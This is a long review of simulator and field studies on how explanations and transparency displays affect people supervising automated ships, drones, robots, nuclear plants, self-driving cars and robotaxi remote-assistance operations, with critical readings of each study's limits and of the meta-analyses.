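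Students in the uninhabited-vehicle task differ from operators in more than training. They have no other work to do, and they learn after every mission whether the advice was right, so they can quickly discover what the Recommender's mistakes look like. An operator who refuses a plan doesn't find out whether it was right.

The map in the task is also always correct. When the Recommender misses a storm, the storm still appears on the screen, so anyone who compares the map with the chart can find the error. Logic puzzles likewise contain everything needed to solve them. When the mist drone's software made a false detection, it was wrong about the scene itself, and the operator had no correct map to check it against. She had to judge from a video whether the mist was real. These experiments therefore show more about how people check a calculation in 12 or 25 seconds than about how they would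 judge doubtful evidence in that time.

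## Simulator studies of people supervising robots, drones, ships and power plants

In the accept-or-reject experiments, participants knew it was time to decide when a recommendation appeared. An operator who supervises a ship, several drones or a reactor often has no such cue. The process runs by itself, and she has to notice when to step in. While she is reading about the process, she isn't watching it. Researchers study this kind of supervision in simulators.

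### Ship navigators

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of a system that keeps a ship from colliding or running aground in 16 simple and complex traffic situations. The display had four versions, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, plans, reasons and data. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the design drew on observations and interviews of 11 navigators and workshops with five.

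The navigators had better situation awareness when the display showed more information, and their workload did not rise. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning.

These two results may be connected. Operators who can take longer over a fuller display need not work harder, so the extra information takes them more time but doesn't raise their workload scores. With a fixed deadline, they would have to read faster or leave something out, which could increase their workload or reduce their understanding. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care when applying transparency to time-critical work.

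How much the delay matters depends on the vessels. Two cargo ships two nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, would meet in four minutes, so a few extra seconds matter little. Two small boats 500 metres apart, approaching head-on at 34 knots each, would meet in about 14 seconds.

Complex traffic lowered the navigators' awareness, increased their workload and slowed their comprehension, whichever display they had. But transparency removed the effect of complex traffic on how well they understood the system's reasoning. Seeing the reasons therefore seems to have been most useful in busy traffic, when operators are also most likely to be short of time.

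A newer study tried a more selective kind of explanation. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that compares the manoeuvre a ship's software has chosen with the original route and with one alternative, such as slowing down. Their planner tries many changes of course and speed, gives each a score on seven costs, and picks the one with the lowest total. The explanation then mentions only the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre most improves on the alternative. Here is an example with invented scores and only four costs:

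| Cost | Chosen: turn right | Alternative: slow down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Breaking the collision rules | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Leaving the planned course | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| Leaving the planned speed | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Total | 30 | 55 | −25 |

The largest saving is in collision risk, so the software would fill in a template about that, using the distance at which the two vessels will pass. The message is very short and probably covers the point a navigator cares about. It is also one-sided, because the method uses only the costs on which the chosen manoeuvre scores better. The operator in this example would not learn that slowing down keeps the ship on its planned course. She also could not tell from the explanation if the planner had weighted the costs badly or overlooked a vessel, because the explanation uses the planner's own scores.

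The timing is more clearly an improvement. The software simulates the traffic ahead in 5-second steps until the planner would next change course or speed, then explains that manoeuvre before it begins. This gives the operator more time without shortening the message, although predictions of other ships' positions become less reliable the further ahead the software simulates.

Four experienced deck officers tried the display on recordings of four encounters. They could pause and rewind, so the study did not test whether officers could read the explanations in time. The officers thought the explanations helped them understand the system, but were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to decide whether to accept a manoeuvre. All four accepted the proposals in the two encounters with only one other vessel. One officer reported paying little attention to the explanation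 in the first of these because the trajectory was enough.

When two ships approached head-on, three of the four officers rejected the planner's proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke one of the collision rules. The planner could not contact anyone, so comparing its own options could not have addressed their objection.

Jose and colleagues conclude that such explanations are valuable in complex encounters but can add to workload in simple ones. Their study had four participants and no condition without explanations, so this is a reasonable guess that still needs testing. It is consistent with the larger experiment, in which showing navigators the system's reasoning helped them cope with complexity.

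### Several drones at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tried an early version of their drone display on 26 students from a course on drone software. A label beside the drone on the map named the event, such as mist, and a separate box gave the drone's response. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. Some asked for shorter messages. The researchers therefore put the event and the response together beside the drone, as in "Mist: flying lower", and called this an event-action pair. An operator no longer has to match the event with a response shown elsewhere, and is less likely to attribute one drone's action to another.

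They then tested the revised display on the untrained viewers described earlier, who each watched one mission. The table gives each group's median workload score and the share of questions about the mission's state that its members answered correctly.

| Mission | Format of explanation | Workload | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone tracks an object it has mistaken for a person | – | 66.0 | 23% |
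| One drone correctly detects mist | Short label | 72.5 | 62.5% |
| Two drones act, one on a false detection | Short labels | 86.0 | 39.5% |
| Two drones act, one on a false detection | Detailed boxes | 84.5 | 32% |
| Two drones act correctly, and one asks for help | – | 74.0 | 49% |

Viewers reported the lowest workload in the mission they understood worst.

In the two missions with a single event, 81% and 83% of these viewers checked the drone's video or said they wanted to. But the video did not resolve the question for most viewers of the false detection, ten of whom said they had trouble recognising objects in it. Operators may need a magnified still or a second pass by the drone to recognise a small object filmed from the air.

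When two drones acted at once, most viewers checked only one video, and about 20% said they had watched both. Even among people who had detailed boxes, only 25% noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking after it found a person. The most common complaint across the five missions was that things happened too fast.

The seven people with drone experience watched all five missions and did better in some respects. With the short labels, six of them knew what both drones were doing, but only two realised that one drone was acting wrongly. Five also believed a person was present when there was none. Experience seems to have helped them follow what the drones were doing more than catch the software's mistakes.

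More viewers understood both events with labels than with boxes, but the groups were so small that the difference was perhaps two or three people, which could easily be chance. The result also can't show that pairing the event with the action helped, because nobody in the main test saw the old display, which put them in separate places. The improvement may have come simply from leaving out the box.

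Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend prioritizing explanations of actions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission, and they accept that operators will miss some of the others. One of the experienced viewers wanted weather alerts to be less prominent for the same reason. This seems right when two drones report at the same time, but the software has to identify which events matter. A false report of mist looks minor but could lead a drone to search the wrong way for the rest of its flight.

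### A rescue robot that gives reasons

The drone study had no group without explanations, but Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, included one. Their 72 participants, most of them aged 25 to 34 and with a master's degree, worked with a simulated robot called RescueBot. Together they had 10 minutes to find eight victims in a small grid of rooms and bring them to a collection point in a set order. Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot:

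- The silent version sent a message only when it needed help.
- The transparent version reported what it was doing and had found, for example that it was moving to a certain room to search it.
- The explainable version added the reason, for example that the room was the closest one nobody had searched.
- The adaptive version gave each kind of reason once and then left it out. When less than 5 minutes remained, it sent only the most important messages.

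People trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated. The researchers found no evidence that messages or reasons added to workload, though with about 18 people per version, they could have missed a modest increase.

Participants did the task twice, and in one round they depended heavily on the robot. The robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so the two had to help each other. In that round, people with the explainable version had better situation awareness than people with the silent one, but people with the transparent or adaptive version did not. Awareness was also more closely linked to the team's performance than in the other round. This makes sense, because people who depend on a robot have more need to know what it is doing.

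Part of the advantage may come from the questions, because two of the eight were about which victims RescueBot could not carry and which it could not identify, and the robot's explanations stated both limits. Without explanations, the robot said only "You should pick up this victim," while the explainable robot added that it was not allowed to carry critically injured adults. People learned something useful, but it was a fixed fact about the robot that a short briefing could have taught them.

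The experiment also provides little evidence on whether adapting to time pressure improves awareness. The researchers froze the task twice to ask questions, first after 2 to 3 minutes and then 1.5 to 2 minutes later. Both freezes came within the first 5 minutes, before the adaptive robot began to cut its messages. The awareness scores therefore test only the rule's other half, which was to give each reason once.

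Reasons also made people rely on the robot more. Verhagen and colleagues measured reliance as the number of victims that a participant found first and RescueBot then rescued. The robot never misidentified or dropped a victim, so leaving work to it was sensible. Greater reliance would be a problem if a robot made mistakes and gave equally fluent reasons for them.

### Reasons and complacency in a convoy

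The software agent in the US Army experiments did make mistakes. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had participants supervise three vehicles travelling through a simulated area. The screen showed a map, camera views, messages from a commander and suggestions from the agent, RoboLeader, which sometimes proposed a different route. Participants accepted or rejected each suggestion and watched the camera views for targets. The researchers counted accepting a wrong suggestion as complacency, which here means much the same as overreliance.

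RoboLeader gave only a recommendation at the lowest level of transparency, added the reason at the middle level, and added the age of the report at the highest. In the first experiment, the map marked possible hazards only on the current route. In the second, it also marked them on the suggested route.

| | Hazards shown on current route only | Hazards shown on both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reason | Reduced complacency | Had little effect on complacency |
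| Adding the age of the report | Brought complacency back and worsened performance | Appeared to encourage complacency and worsened performance |

In the first experiment, the reason helped people without slowing them down or adding to their workload, and they also seem to have spotted targets better. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) describes the same work more fully. With the middle level of reasoning, people were about equally complacent whether the map showed one route's hazards or both. This is probably because the reason partly replaced information missing from the map, so it had less to add once the map was complete.

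In the second experiment, people who saw how old a report was decided faster but did worse. This is more surprising, because the age of a report is short and relevant information. The participants had time to read it, but they may have been unable to work out what it meant and left the choice to RoboLeader. If a report of fog is six hours old, for example, the fog may have lifted or thickened, and the operator could not tell which from the screen.

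This harm is separate from the time spent reading, so measuring comprehension time alone would miss it, and a shorter message would not fix it. The operator needs information that resolves the doubt, such as a current picture of the road or a clear statement of what the agent assumed about the fog. Wright suggests that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm. People with the fuller map rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions at every level of reasoning, but this is an improvement only when the suggestions are wrong.

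The benefits can be uncertain when people only watch, as another Army project shows. In Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, 45 students monitored a robot vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw the vehicle's current status. A second also saw which areas would help or hinder it, and a third saw all of this plus its predicted status and the uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload, and trust rose only in the second group. The report nonetheless concludes that such displays could improve awareness.

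A later study of the same robot by Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, did find a significant effect on awareness, again with no difference in workload. The first study averaged 15 people per group, so it may have been too small to detect the effect.

### Nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a simulator that reproduces the full plant. Such crews have a whole control room to watch, whereas students in a laboratory can attend to one robot.

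Their first two experiments studied automation attached to individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks. An interlock prevents an action under certain conditions. For example, it might stop a pump from starting while a valve is closed, and an operator who doesn't know this could easily conclude that the pump is broken. Displays that showed this kind of automation appeared to improve the crews' performance.

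In the third experiment, a software agent carried out the plant's operating procedures, which crews normally perform themselves, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefit did not appear this time. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in assuming that because transparency helps with components, it will also help with agents.

There are several plausible reasons for the difference. An interlock usually has a simple cause that can be shown beside the pump it affects, where the operator is already looking. A procedure has many steps, and whether the next one is right depends on the state of much of the plant, so the operator has to look back and forth between the agent's display and the plant's instruments to judge it. She also now watches the agent carry out the procedure instead of doing it herself, which may leave her less prepared for its details.

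The third experiment changed the automation, the display and the crew's role together, so it can't show which of these mattered. The location of the information may well have mattered, since a 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that the effects of transparency varied with how closely designers had built it into the main display. Failing to find a benefit is also not evidence of harm, and the agent displays may have been useful for something the experiment did not measure.

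### Novices, experts and working pilots

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja et al., 2021) studied people working with a robot partner on a building task in the video game *Minecraft*. Its first experiment showed that explanations of the robot's decisions could improve situation awareness. In the second, explanations improved novices' performance, though the added information could also overload novices, while experts did worse with explanations than without.

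The researchers concluded that the explanation took more of the experts' attention than its information justified. This fits the earlier example of the well-trained operator, for whom an explanation offered too little benefit to justify the delay. However, someone can be expert at a task without knowing how a new robot fails, as when the experienced drone viewers believed a false detection.

One attractive option is to give experts their explanations before the task. In a simplified ship-collision task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*) told people in the instructions which features of the situation an imperfect decision aid used. People followed the aid more and performed better, and the explanation took no time during the task.

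Interviews with working pilots suggest what experts want to know during a flight. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, interviewed five Royal Air Force and four commercial pilots of medium and large drones, who had flown such aircraft for an average of 527 hours. Each pilot described one time they had stepped in during automated flight and one time the system had prompted them to step in.

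In three of the nine cases in which the pilot acted first, the aircraft had a developing fault that the system had not yet reported, so the system had nothing to explain. The pilots had to work from the information in front of them, and they mentioned what the displays showed more than any other topic. Removing ordinary readings to make room for explanations could therefore take away the operator's best chance of noticing such a fault.

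When the system prompted the intervention, pilots often described looking for the cause so that they could choose a response. Four of these nine events were failures of air data sensors, which measure things such as airspeed. In these cases it is worth taking several seconds to find the cause, because losing the airspeed reading calls for a different response than the aircraft actually slowing down too much. These are nine people's memories of events that ended without a crash, so they are better evidence of what pilots look for than of how often finding it helps them.

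### Why detail helped in some studies and hurt in others

The difference seems to depend more on whether the operator can use the detail than on how much information she gets. Navigators benefited from several layers of information, while adding the age of one report was enough to undo the benefit of RoboLeader's reasons. A reason that fills a gap in the map helps the operator judge a route, and a reason for an interlock tells her why the pump won't start, but the age of a fog report raised a doubt she could not settle.

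The same detail can also be useful at some times and not others. The navigators interpreted one traffic situation at a time, but the drone viewers had to divide their attention between two drones, a map and several videos. For the mist drone, this suggests showing the full box when no other drone has anything to report, and switching to short labels when a second drone acts. The operator could open the box once the more urgent event was over.

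These comparisons are tentative because the studies used different people, machines and measures. A better experiment would give the same operators the same explanation with one or two events to handle and 10 or 60 seconds to respond. None of these studies did so, and several set no deadline for individual responses. Their results are therefore better evidence about competing demands on attention than about how much time operators need for an explanation.

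Much of the benefit also came from operators understanding a system that was working properly. RescueBot made no identification errors, and the ship planner that Jose and colleagues tested had perfect information about the other vessels' positions. Of these studies, the convoy experiments most clearly show reasons helping people reject bad advice, but the reasons helped only when they were unambiguous and the map was incomplete.

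## Studies of drivers and remote vehicle operators

Some automated cars let drivers look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. Unlike supervisors of ships and drones, these drivers don't have to notice for themselves when to step in, but they have only seconds to find out what is happening and respond.

### The takeover request

Some cars drive themselves in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in clear weather. When the software meets something it can't handle, such as a closed lane, the car signals the driver to take over with an alarm or a display, and she stops whatever she was doing and takes the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect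 when she turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pushes the brake pedal past 10% of its range.

An earlier analysis found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over control, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took longer in heavy traffic (3.52 seconds) than in light traffic (2.58 seconds). A minority of drivers are much slower than average, so a time budget based on the average would give them too little time.

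Experimenters commonly give drivers 7 seconds to take over, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 230 metres. This figure is more a convention than a finding. The review lists 11 studies that recommended a time budget, and eight of them recommended one at least as long as the longest they had tested. Drivers may dismiss a request as a false alarm if it comes too early, but most of these studies did not test budgets long enough to find that limit.

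Drivers can respond quickly without understanding the situation. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds when they had 5 seconds and in 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Liang and colleagues associate having less time with worse driving after the takeover, and they report that Gold's drivers had low situation awareness even with 7 seconds.

A driver taking over from the software still has time to hear a few words. "Lane closed ahead, move left" takes about 2 seconds, and she can listen while she reaches for the wheel. "Camera confidence below threshold" takes about as long and explains why the software handed over control, but it doesn't help her steer. She needs to hear about the road first, and the explanation of the software can usually wait until the car is under control.

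### What the car is doing, and why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared telling drivers what the car was doing with telling them why. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12 km course themselves, and the car braked automatically when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

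Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both the action and the reason. The group that heard both drove most safely but reported more negative feelings, such as anxiety and annoyance, than the other groups. Those who heard only the reason felt best about the drive. A manufacturer that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would therefore have rejected the one associated with the safest driving.

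Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car, and that the combined message was too much to take in. It may also have been too long. Its seven words take nearly 3 seconds to say, compared with less than a second for "Obstacle ahead", so the car would have started braking before the message was over.

The evidence on safety is weak. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, and only the number of times drivers left the road differed significantly. The reported statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, slightly above the threshold of about 0.008 after correcting for six measures (0.05 ÷ 6). Among students who did not hear what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference to how often they left the road. The study gives some evidence that announcing an action without its reason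 is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that giving the reason is safer than silence.

The students were also steering throughout, with their eyes on the road. A driver who looks up from a phone after a takeover request has not seen the obstacle, so the reason for the request may be more useful to her than it was to the students.

### Before or after the car acts

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people. They sat in the driver's seat of a simulated car that did all the driving and never asked them to take over, so they were effectively passengers. Each person took four drives of 6 to 8 minutes, and each drive included three unexpected events. On one drive the car explained its actions 7 seconds beforehand, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another it explained them within a second afterwards. On a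 third it gave the explanation and then, 7 seconds later, asked for permission to act. On the remaining drive it gave no explanations.

People rated their trust in the car highest when it explained its actions in advance. Explanations given afterwards did not raise trust above the level without explanations, and neither did asking for permission. However, when people ranked all four drives, they placed the car that asked for permission near the top. They rated that car as less intelligent than the one that explained itself and went ahead.

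Workload and anxiety did not differ significantly between the drives. This is weak evidence about whether explanations burden an operator, because the participants had nothing to do and therefore had attention to spare. Their average workload was only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20.

Each drive also had its own events, so some of the difference in trust between advance and late explanations could come from the events rather than the timing. The advance explanations covered an oversized vehicle, reported traffic and an approaching police car, while the late ones covered a police car on the shoulder, a truck that had stopped abruptly and a road hazard. A real car can't give 7 seconds' notice of a truck that stops abruptly, so late explanations will tend to accompany the more alarming manoeuvres.

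Du and colleagues studied trust because they wanted to know whether people would adopt automated cars. A passenger's opinion is the right measure for that, but it can't show whether somebody would take the wheel in time or refuse a bad manoeuvre, and every manoeuvre in their simulator was reasonable. An earlier experiment they describe, by Körber and colleagues (2018), did include takeovers. Explaining a takeover request afterwards made people feel that they better understood the system and the reason for the takeover, but did not significantly increase their trust. Such explanations could improve safety if they help drivers respond better the next time, but a feeling of understanding is weak evidence of that.

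### Sound, displays and staged requests

Yoon and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Liang and colleagues, found that people watching a video took over on average 2.42 seconds after a visual signal, 2.23 seconds after a sound and 1.97 seconds after both together. The order was the same for people on the phone. These differences are small compared with the variation between individuals, whose times typically varied by about a second around each average. The signals also gave no reasons, so the results show how to get a driver's attention but not how to explain something to her.

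Adding a visual explanation to sound may have limited benefit for drivers. Chen, Chen and Bisantz (2023) had 40 drivers in a simulator listen to continuous sound that conveyed information about the automated driving. When the automation became less reliable, some drivers also saw information about the specific situation. This information helped them process what they saw but did not change whether or when they took over. The presence of a hazard did affect their decisions, which suggests that they relied mainly on watching the road.

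Designers have more freedom when the car can foresee the handover, as with a motorway exit on a planned route. *When there is no rush to take over* tested a three-stage request for such an exit with 32 people in a simulator. The driver receives information first, then a warning and finally a command. She can take in the reason during the first stage, when nothing is urgent, so the command can be a word or two. A sudden obstacle leaves time only for the command.

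*Your Interface, Your Control* proposes adapting the display as well. In its two simulator studies, drivers typed text or did visual searches until the takeover request came. For harmless takeovers in complicated surroundings, it recommends longer time budgets and head-up displays, which put information in the driver's view of the road. For hazards in simple surroundings, it recommends shorter time budgets and a display lower down. Designers can follow the advice about time budgets only when the car detects the problem early enough to allow a choice.

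Drivers can also learn from explanations given before they drive. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues had 41 novices watch an AI coach demonstrate high-performance driving and explain what it was doing or why, through speech alone or with visual aids. The novices' driving improved. Kaufman's group concluded that both kinds of information were useful, but that too much information overwhelmed people even though they were only watching.

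### When the explanation is wrong

All these messages were true. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) also tested false ones. Its 232 participants watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds online and rated the car as if they were passengers. Each person saw every drive in three versions, with the same driving but different messages. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, the correct message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also gave the wrong action, merging right.

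| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people lost confidence in the driving even though it had not changed. The reaction is partly reasonable, because a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misread the scene, and next time the mistake could affect how it drives. How much the viewer should worry depends on whether the same process produces both the explanation and the driving. If a separate program wrote the explanation, the car may have detected the pedestrian correctly. Whether the two share a process is also an open question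 for driving models that generate their own explanations.

A false explanation can usefully warn an operator that something is wrong. A drone operator who reads "mist" but sees clear air in the video has found a fault in the software. The same suspicion does harm if it leads a driver to take the wheel from a car that is braking correctly for a pedestrian. The experiment can't be used to distinguish these cases because the viewers had no controls and the car never made a mistake. The researchers removed three scenarios in which its driving turned out to be imperfect. Distrust was therefore never the right response to the driving the viewers saw, and the 84% who would have taken over from the car with the worst explanations would have gained nothing.

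People may also miss such errors more often on the road than the viewers did, since the viewers had nothing else to do and could compare three accounts of the same event. Kaufman and colleagues cite other research in which non-experts tended to believe an AI's wrong explanations.

A vaguer message would avoid some errors. "Braking, obstacle ahead" is shorter and is true whether the obstacle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, but it gives the driver less to check. In a takeover this is probably a good tradeoff, since the driver needs to avoid the obstacle whatever it is. An operator who has to judge whether the software has recognised something correctly needs a more specific message.

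### Operators outside the vehicle

A driver who looks up after a takeover request has at least felt the car slow down or swerve. A remote operator sees what the cameras show, but she has no sense of the slope, the tyres' grip or how hard the vehicle braked unless the display provides it. She may also have been dealing with another vehicle just before. Her display therefore has to show recent events, including how the vehicle got where it is and what it has already tried.

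For *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman had 33 people act as remote operators of a ground vehicle carrying supplies. Participants watched recorded simulations in which a drone flew ahead of the vehicle and filmed the route. In half of the cases, the drone's pictures conflicted with the vehicle's own sensors. In one version of the task, participants answered takeover requests.

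Conflicting pictures made people more likely to take manual control, but did not significantly slow their decisions. The drone passes each place before the vehicle does, so a conflict can mean that a sensor is wrong or that the scene has changed since the drone flew over. Operators who decide just as quickly when the pictures conflict as when they agree may not be working out which it is. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference between the two views and letting the operator replay what the drone saw. The replay would help an operator who joins halfway through, but watching it would use up part of her time budget.

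Answering takeover requests made people feel more responsible than watching a vehicle that never asked for help, without a matching rise in workload.

### Why "no action needed" is useful

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied people who only monitor. In 15-minute trials, their 24 participants watched video from three, five, seven or nine automated cars on one screen and looked for cars that were stuck and needed a remote driver. Each video had a timer showing how long the car had been stationary and a message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". It also had a coloured border, which was green for a moving car and red for one that might be unable to continue. The border usually turned amber after the car had been stationary for 10 seconds, and participants had learned that amber meant the stop was probably temporary.

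In each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert for one car's last stop. They expected people to miss more of the cars that needed help. Instead, people intervened more often, both at harmless stops and at stops designed to prompt an intervention.

Bogg and Birrell think that people feel pressure to act when a car isn't moving, and that the alert relieved this pressure by indicating that the software had registered the stop. The rest of their data fits this explanation. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which participants could not see and which took 45 seconds on average. One participant described starting to doubt that the stop was deliberate as the seconds passed without news.

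The effect may have another cause. Participants had learned to expect the amber alert, so its absence was odd. If the border stayed green, it indicated that the car was moving while the timer showed that it wasn't, which anyone might take for a fault. The missing alert also always came at the end of a video, when people may have behaved differently anyway. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an expected reassurance does not appear, and a display that never had an amber alert might not produce the same interventions.

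It is still useful to tell an operator watching nine cars that a stop needs no action. Every harmless stop she investigates takes her attention from a car that might be in trouble, and calling a remote driver takes up that person's time too. But the alert also reassured people when it shouldn't have, and they intervened less often in the stops that the researchers had designed to prompt intervention.

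A better message would include a reason and a time limit, for example "Passenger boarding, should leave within 60 seconds". The operator could then ignore the car for a minute and would have reason to check it if it was still there afterwards. Several participants asked for this kind of information about passengers. The amber colour did not show why the car had stopped or when it would leave, and the timer kept counting in the meantime.

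Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when all is well and no message when the software is unsure. The second recommendation is risky because silence could also mean a lost connection. An explicit "unsure, please check" would probably have been safer and worked better, since participants helped 92% of the time when a car requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. These figures also show how far people follow the messages, so participants would usually have left a car alone when it was wrongly confident.

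### What robotaxi companies have published

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, far more than the nine in the experiment. Agents can cover so many vehicles because they don't watch them. *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, a news summary, reports that the vehicles request help when they need it and agents do not passively monitor the video. The absence of a request therefore means that no action is needed, and the agent's difficulty is joining an event she hasn't seen develop.

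Most of Waymo's remote agents can only give advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Agents at May Mobility can approve or suggest manoeuvres, and those at Tesla can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

How fast the agents answer is harder to establish. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long a vehicle's request waits before a human begins to deal with it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the findings, gives figures only for latency, the delay in sending data between the vehicle and the agent. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its US agents and 250 for those in the Philippines. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, and all seven companies declined to disclose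 how often their agents step in.

The report treats Waymo's extra tenth of a second as a serious concern. It could matter to someone steering remotely, but it is small compared with the seconds an agent advising a stopped car needs to understand the scene. Nobody has published figures for how long that takes. According to the same news summary, Waymo said that its vehicles resolve most requests before a human responds. That suggests many requests are not urgent, but it doesn't show how long the difficult ones wait.

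Writing for the driverless truck maker Aurora, Interiano (2026) states in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that slow replies from its specialists should not affect safety. If no specialist responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. This is a sensible way to handle a time limit that a human might miss, provided there is somewhere safe to stop.

Interiano also writes that Aurora's specialists take courses, shadow colleagues, practise with assistance and pass skill assessments before working 12-hour shifts with breaks. The letter does not describe what appears on a specialist's screen when a truck signals for help, or how much of the preceding minute the specialist can see.

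The companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. His office contrasts this with a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. His office asks whether the agent was looking at an outdated picture, but gives no evidence that she was. The vehicle had requested human help because its software was uncertain, and that uncertainty may also have made it harder for the software to detect a wrong answer.

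## Reviews and meta-analyses of the experiments

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to be conclusive on their own, and some contradicted one another. Reviewers try to get a clearer answer by combining them. In a systematic review, they search for studies by fixed rules and compare the findings. In a meta-analysis, they also convert the results to a common scale and average them.

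Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and saw a trend towards better situation awareness and performance with transparency, without added workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, reported large benefits from transparency. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found little evidence that transparency helps in general. Tatasciore and colleagues combined their own laboratory's experiments on uninhabited vehicles and found that transparency helped people accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice.

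| Reviewers | Experiments | What they compared | Result for performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Less and more transparency in safety-critical work | Trend towards improvement |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Adding or increasing transparency | Far fewer errors |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 of 46 eligible | Displays with and without one kind of information | No clear average improvement |
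| Tatasciore and colleagues | 6 | Low and high transparency in one task | More good advice accepted, no more bad advice rejected |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers combined different experiments and asked different questions.

### Which experiments they combined

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases, found 1,575 papers and kept 17. They included only peer-reviewed experiments on safety-critical work, and excluded technical reports and book chapters. This removes some careless work, but it may also remove experiments that found no effect, which journals are less likely to publish. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this publication bias or assessed the quality of the studies when presenting the results in 2023.

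Tatasciore and colleagues argue that an average should include every result, and they included their two newest experiments, which showed no clear benefit from transparency. However, they seem to have left out an earlier experiment on a similar task by Loft and colleagues, in which transparency did not make decisions more accurate. They describe all four older experiments in their analysis as showing a benefit, which doesn't fit that result. There may be a good reason for leaving it out, such as differences between the displays, but including it would probably have lowered the average.

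Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each outcome improved, got worse or stayed the same instead of calculating averages, because some papers reported too few statistics. This method is weak because small experiments often miss real effects. With 15 people in each of two groups, an experiment would detect an improvement of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time. The 17 experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, so some of the "no effect" results may be improvements that the researchers couldn't detect.

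The number of papers also overstates the amount of independent evidence. The benefits that van de Merwe and colleagues report for supervisors come mainly from three papers, two of them written by the same four researchers. The other is Skraaning and Jamieson's study of nuclear control rooms, which also contains the clearest warning. In that study's third experiment, where a software agent ran the plant, crews noticed fewer deviations and made fewer checks when they had the agent's displays. The reviewers suggest that these displays may have drawn attention away from the plant.

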